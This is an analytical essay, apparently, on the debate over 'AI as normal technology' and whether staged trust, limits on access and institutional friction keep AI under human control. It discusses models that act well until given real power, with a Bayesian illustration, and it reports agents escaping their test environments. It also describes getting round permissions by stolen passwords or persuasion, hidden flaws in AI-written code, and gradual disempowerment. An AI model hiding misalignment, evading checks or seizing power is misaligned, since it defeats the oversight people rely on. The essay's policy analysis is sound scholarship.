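In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a danger with two steps, in which more capable systems may gain more power and powerful systems may then escape control. People who fear superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, tend to think nobody can prevent the first step, so they work on alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor would prevent it by keeping power away from capable systems. Limits based on liability, accountability and reliability are part of this strategy, which suits a gradual handover because a person could refuse each transfer. The strategy works against a seizure of power only if the system cannot take what people refuse to give it. An AI system trying to seize power, like a human attacker, would not have to wait for slow organisations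 to adopt it.

### Systems that perform well until it matters

The restraints respond to errors that people can see. Insurers wait for claims, courts wait for injuries, and a hospital drops a program that keeps missing tumours. A misaligned system might make fewer ordinary mistakes than its rivals and so pass all these checks faster. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, makes this point in response to the prediction that poorly controlled AI will be too error-prone to make business sense. Even a model that rarely makes mistakes can be dangerous, because a single failure could be disastrous.

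Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on organisations extending trust to AI in stages. They argue that if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. For systems that hide their aims, they point out that developers already test for deception and can examine a model's internals, which an employer cannot do with a dishonest employee. AI can also help detect deception, and defences outside the model, such as secure infrastructure, would still offer protection if the tests missed something.

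The value of staged trust depends on how often a bad system gives itself away. Let *π* be the chance, before any trial, that a model is dangerously misaligned, and *ε* the chance that such a model reveals this in any one task. If a good model never raises a false alarm, the chance that the model is dangerous after *n* clean tasks is

*π*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / (*π*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + 1 − *π*)

If a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous before a trial, and a dangerous model would visibly misbehave about once in 1,000 tasks, then 1,000 tasks without misbehavior reduce the chance to about 4%, and 5,000 reduce it to less than 0.1%. If a dangerous model would misbehave only once in a million tasks, 5,000 clean tasks leave the chance at almost exactly 10%. The same would be true, however long the trial lasted, of a model that could distinguish minor work from real power and waited for that power before misbehaving.

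So far, models have not been good at waiting for a better chance to misbehave. The agents that escaped their developers' test environments gave the kind of early warning that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. But such incidents cannot show how many models behaved well for the wrong reasons, and Narayanan and Kapoor have since conceded much of this point. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) agrees that AI systems will continue to be misaligned on the current trajectory, "often in ways that aren't detected by evaluations". It concludes that people should treat every system as possibly misaligned and never give it enough power to cause a catastrophe. That is sound advice, but it means that safety depends on limiting the systems' access, and no longer on people discovering mistakes in time.

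### Losing control through the exposed sectors

Limits on access help only if they cover the places where power can accumulate. They are weak in software, AI research, government agencies and social media feeds, and humans might lose control through those areas alone. AI companies are the main worry. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (Foundation for American Innovation, February 2026) predicted that within a year or two each leading laboratory's effective workforce would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of it AI.

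Narayanan and Kapoor recognise a version of this problem in a 2025 essay. They imagine an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys data on a catastrophic scale. The later bankruptcy of the company responsible would be little comfort. They blame the concentration of power more than the AI, and recommend decentralisation and resilience, meaning the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

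An automated laboratory still needs other people's permission to do most things in the world, and this is the best answer to the objection. It cannot pass a law, command troops or give patients an untested drug. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. In his 2026 keynote, Narayanan gave the example of clinical trials, which often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years, no matter how quickly the drug was designed.

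This is a good reason to doubt that a breakthrough in one laboratory would transform the economy within months. It is a weaker reason to expect humans to stay in control, because a system may get round a permission by stealing a password or persuading somebody to grant it. The two sides disagree about persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology* cites a controlled study from 2025 in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was usually more persuasive than people in one-on-one debates. But people who lose a debate give up nothing, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already criticised similar tests for asking people to give up very little, in one case a £20 bonus that went to charity. The debate study did not test harder tasks, such as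 persuading a bank employee to break the rules and risk her job.

Protected sectors also depend on exposed ones. A power company may forbid AI to operate its grid but still buy its control software from a firm whose AI agents wrote most of the code. If that code has a hidden flaw, AI may still be able to get into the grid's systems despite the ban. The reply therefore holds best where the protected organisation can check what it buys or can operate without it.

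### Delay that nobody uses

Slower delegation gives people time, but that time protects them only if they use it. The restraints mostly delay the use of AI while developers keep improving the models, so the system regulators finally approve may be far more capable than the one they had in mind when they wrote the rules.

The table shows how an agent's 50% time horizon would grow from 40 hours during delays of different lengths, at the two doubling times METR has reported. The figures are based on 2,000 working hours in a year.

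| Delay | Horizon if it doubles every 7 months | Horizon if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 working weeks | 10 working weeks |
| 2 years | 11 working weeks | 2 working years |
| 5 years | 8 working years | 2,000 working years |

The bottom right-hand figure is only illustrative, since few tasks are that long and the trend may not last. But even at the slower pace, after a five-year delay agents would be able to attempt projects now given to whole teams. At the recent pace, going from 50% to 99% reliability would take about two of those years.

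There is a lot to do in that time. The common-ground statement calls for research on alignment, including ways to read a model's reasoning and to supervise systems that people cannot easily check. It also calls for independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. Kulveit and colleagues would add ways to measure human influence, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and how much money it spends unsupervised. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, so part of the delay would be needed to find one. LawAI's *Radical Optionality* starts from a real possibility that, within ten years, AI will transform society as much as the industrial revolution did. On that view, governments should prepare before they know which dangers are real.

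In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that even measures both sides support had yet to produce concrete federal action. They blamed the vetoes and procedures that American government has accumulated over decades. This is a problem for their own strategy, which needs many agencies to act together. *Won’t the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, describes another reason for inaction. It reports frequent encounters with policymakers who think the companies have AI under control, and with people in the industry who expect regulation to solve the problem.

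Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 458* (2026) that slowing AI development to give humanity time to deal with the implications would probably be good, if somebody could do it elegantly. He sees no coordinated global slowdown under way.

The most hopeful reply is that societies can react without a plan. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing only feedback that makes matters worse. Jedlička expects people to organise, form alliances and fight over AI, as they have over earlier technologies. The expectation of very powerful AI could change politics before the AI arrives, just as a rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers believe it and withdraw their money. Slow delegation would then help by leaving people with jobs, votes and skills during the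 conflict.

Events in 2026 give this some support. Illinois made large developers hire outside auditors, and members of Congress drafted bills that would let the government block dangerous models. However, Jedlička does not predict that the reaction will be wise. A public angry about lost jobs might win protection for jobs but no limits on the laboratories. Kulveit and colleagues also discuss protest, mainly to explain why it could stop working. A state that no longer needed its citizens' labour or taxes would have less reason to listen to them, and AI surveillance could help it break up opposition early. If this is right, people have to react while they still have some economic power, and slower delegation would give them more time to do so.

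### Authority without knowledge

People might keep every formal power and still lose control. Kulveit and colleagues describe a government in which politicians make the decisions but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and even what the existing law is. Elections continue and oversight boards still meet, but a board that wants to examine an AI system's work needs another AI system to explain it. A person still approves each decision, so no firm or agency has delegated anything in the strict sense.

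The restraints do little to prevent this kind of dependence on AI advice. A rule that a minister must sign a decision does not control where the minister's opinions come from, and a minister might read every page carefully and still have no independent way to judge it. The dependence also does not require one all-powerful adviser. A commenter in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* points out that chief executives could defer many decisions to a collection of narrow AI tools, none of which looks like a ruler.

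Kulveit and colleagues also argue that institutions serve people's interests partly because they need people's work and taxes, not only because of voting and other deliberate choices. Workers receive about 60% of American national income, and states have needed citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies. Governments funded by oil instead of taxes tend to be less responsive to their citizens, and AI could have a similar effect if it produced most of a country's wealth. A law requiring human approval of AI decisions would not restore the state's need for its citizens. Partly for this reason, they expect limits on AI's influence to "serve mostly as stopgaps". The more money such a limit costs, the harder firms will try to avoid it, and countries that refuse to adopt it may become the richest.

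Accountability could help keep humans in control, because an official who could lose her career over a bad decision has a reason to understand it, and so to keep the skills she needs to question an AI. Narayanan describes a "dependence spiral", in which people use AI for work they have not mastered and then lose what little skill they had. He recommends mastering a task before using AI for it, and spends about ten hours a week learning new subjects and ways of working.

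Ten hours of practice leaves 30 hours of a 40-hour week for producing work. A colleague who used all 40 with the same tools would produce a third more in the short run, so an employer under pressure might not pay for the practice. Personal accountability may not give people a reason to practice either. It exposes them to punishment for decisions that go wrong and that they cannot defend, but following a system with an excellent record is easy to defend. The mock jurors were kinder to a radiologist when AI had made the same mistake, which suggests how this could work. An accountable official would want to be able to explain the machine's advice, but she might see no benefit in being able to manage without it.

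People keep their skills better when a rule requires them to practice. Airline pilots must regularly pass simulator tests on emergencies that most of them will never face. Legislators and ministers take no such test. A parliament could set up something similar by paying for its own analysts or having staff draft some laws without AI, but the duty to answer for decisions will not by itself lead to such arrangements.

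Narayanan doubts that people will want to hand over their most open-ended choices. In an interview quoted in *AI Links, 7/18/2026* (Kling, 2026), he expects AI to do any task that people can specify precisely, and humans to keep work that lacks a specification, such as deciding what to do next, because of "unknown unknowns". This is a reasonable forecast for organisations that have suffered from unexpected problems. It applies less to a minister who makes the final choice herself from three options that an AI system wrote.

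### How the two sides have moved

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their main thesis since April 2025 but are now more open to the possibility of a break in the trend. In September 2025 they thought AI researchers were nowhere near recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors. In July 2026 Narayanan told a machine-learning conference that it was achievable in the laboratory, though he thought it would not immediately put people out of work. He defended the framework "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs. He also noted that "recursive self-improvement" can mean anything from automatic fine-tuning to replacing all the world's AI researchers.

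Their team has begun to test the more ambitious version. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and had the papers' human authors grade the results. As of August, the team's conclusion was that agents can't yet do such research (AI as Normal Technology, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*). Two papers are a small sample, and agents are improving quickly in this field.

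Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded more about economics than about danger. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepts that AI's effects on jobs look normal so far, but not that its risks do. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that restricting access to powerful models would gain only months, because rivals soon catch up, and that governments should instead strengthen hospitals, power grids and other likely targets. *AI is not normal technology* grants that they may be right about slow adoption, but objects that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not AI. The objection is fair but limited, because the sceptics' argument is about institutions.

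Narayanan and Kapoor came closest to their opponents in the common-ground statement of November 2025, which they wrote with the group that published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and rapidly overtakes people. Both sides agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI", which they defined as systems that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that if strong AGI arrived within a decade, the result would not be normal. Three members of the *AI 2027* group gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for it, two to four years later than their estimates when they published the scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect it soon, because they think such a system would have to learn from slow experience in the real world.

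Some of their shared forecasts already look too cautious. The statement says that AI will not be able to work autonomously for long periods before strong AGI, and that it will still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. A year after the statement, agents could finish software tasks that take a person a working week. *AI is not normal technology* also reports that an OpenAI model had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. Either strong AGI is closer than the signatories thought, or AI can become quite abnormal before it arrives. The *AI 2027* team allowed for the second possibility in a footnote.

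The signatories also agreed that today's AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, government decisions, data centres and technology companies. The *AI 2027* team would consider handing over important responsibilities later, once somebody had rigorously shown the systems to be aligned or under adequate control. Narayanan objects to AI owning and running companies even if it is aligned, because he thinks the damage to human dignity and democracy would be catastrophic. No law enforces the agreement inside the AI companies, so OpenAI can decide for itself how much of its laboratory its planned automated researcher will run.
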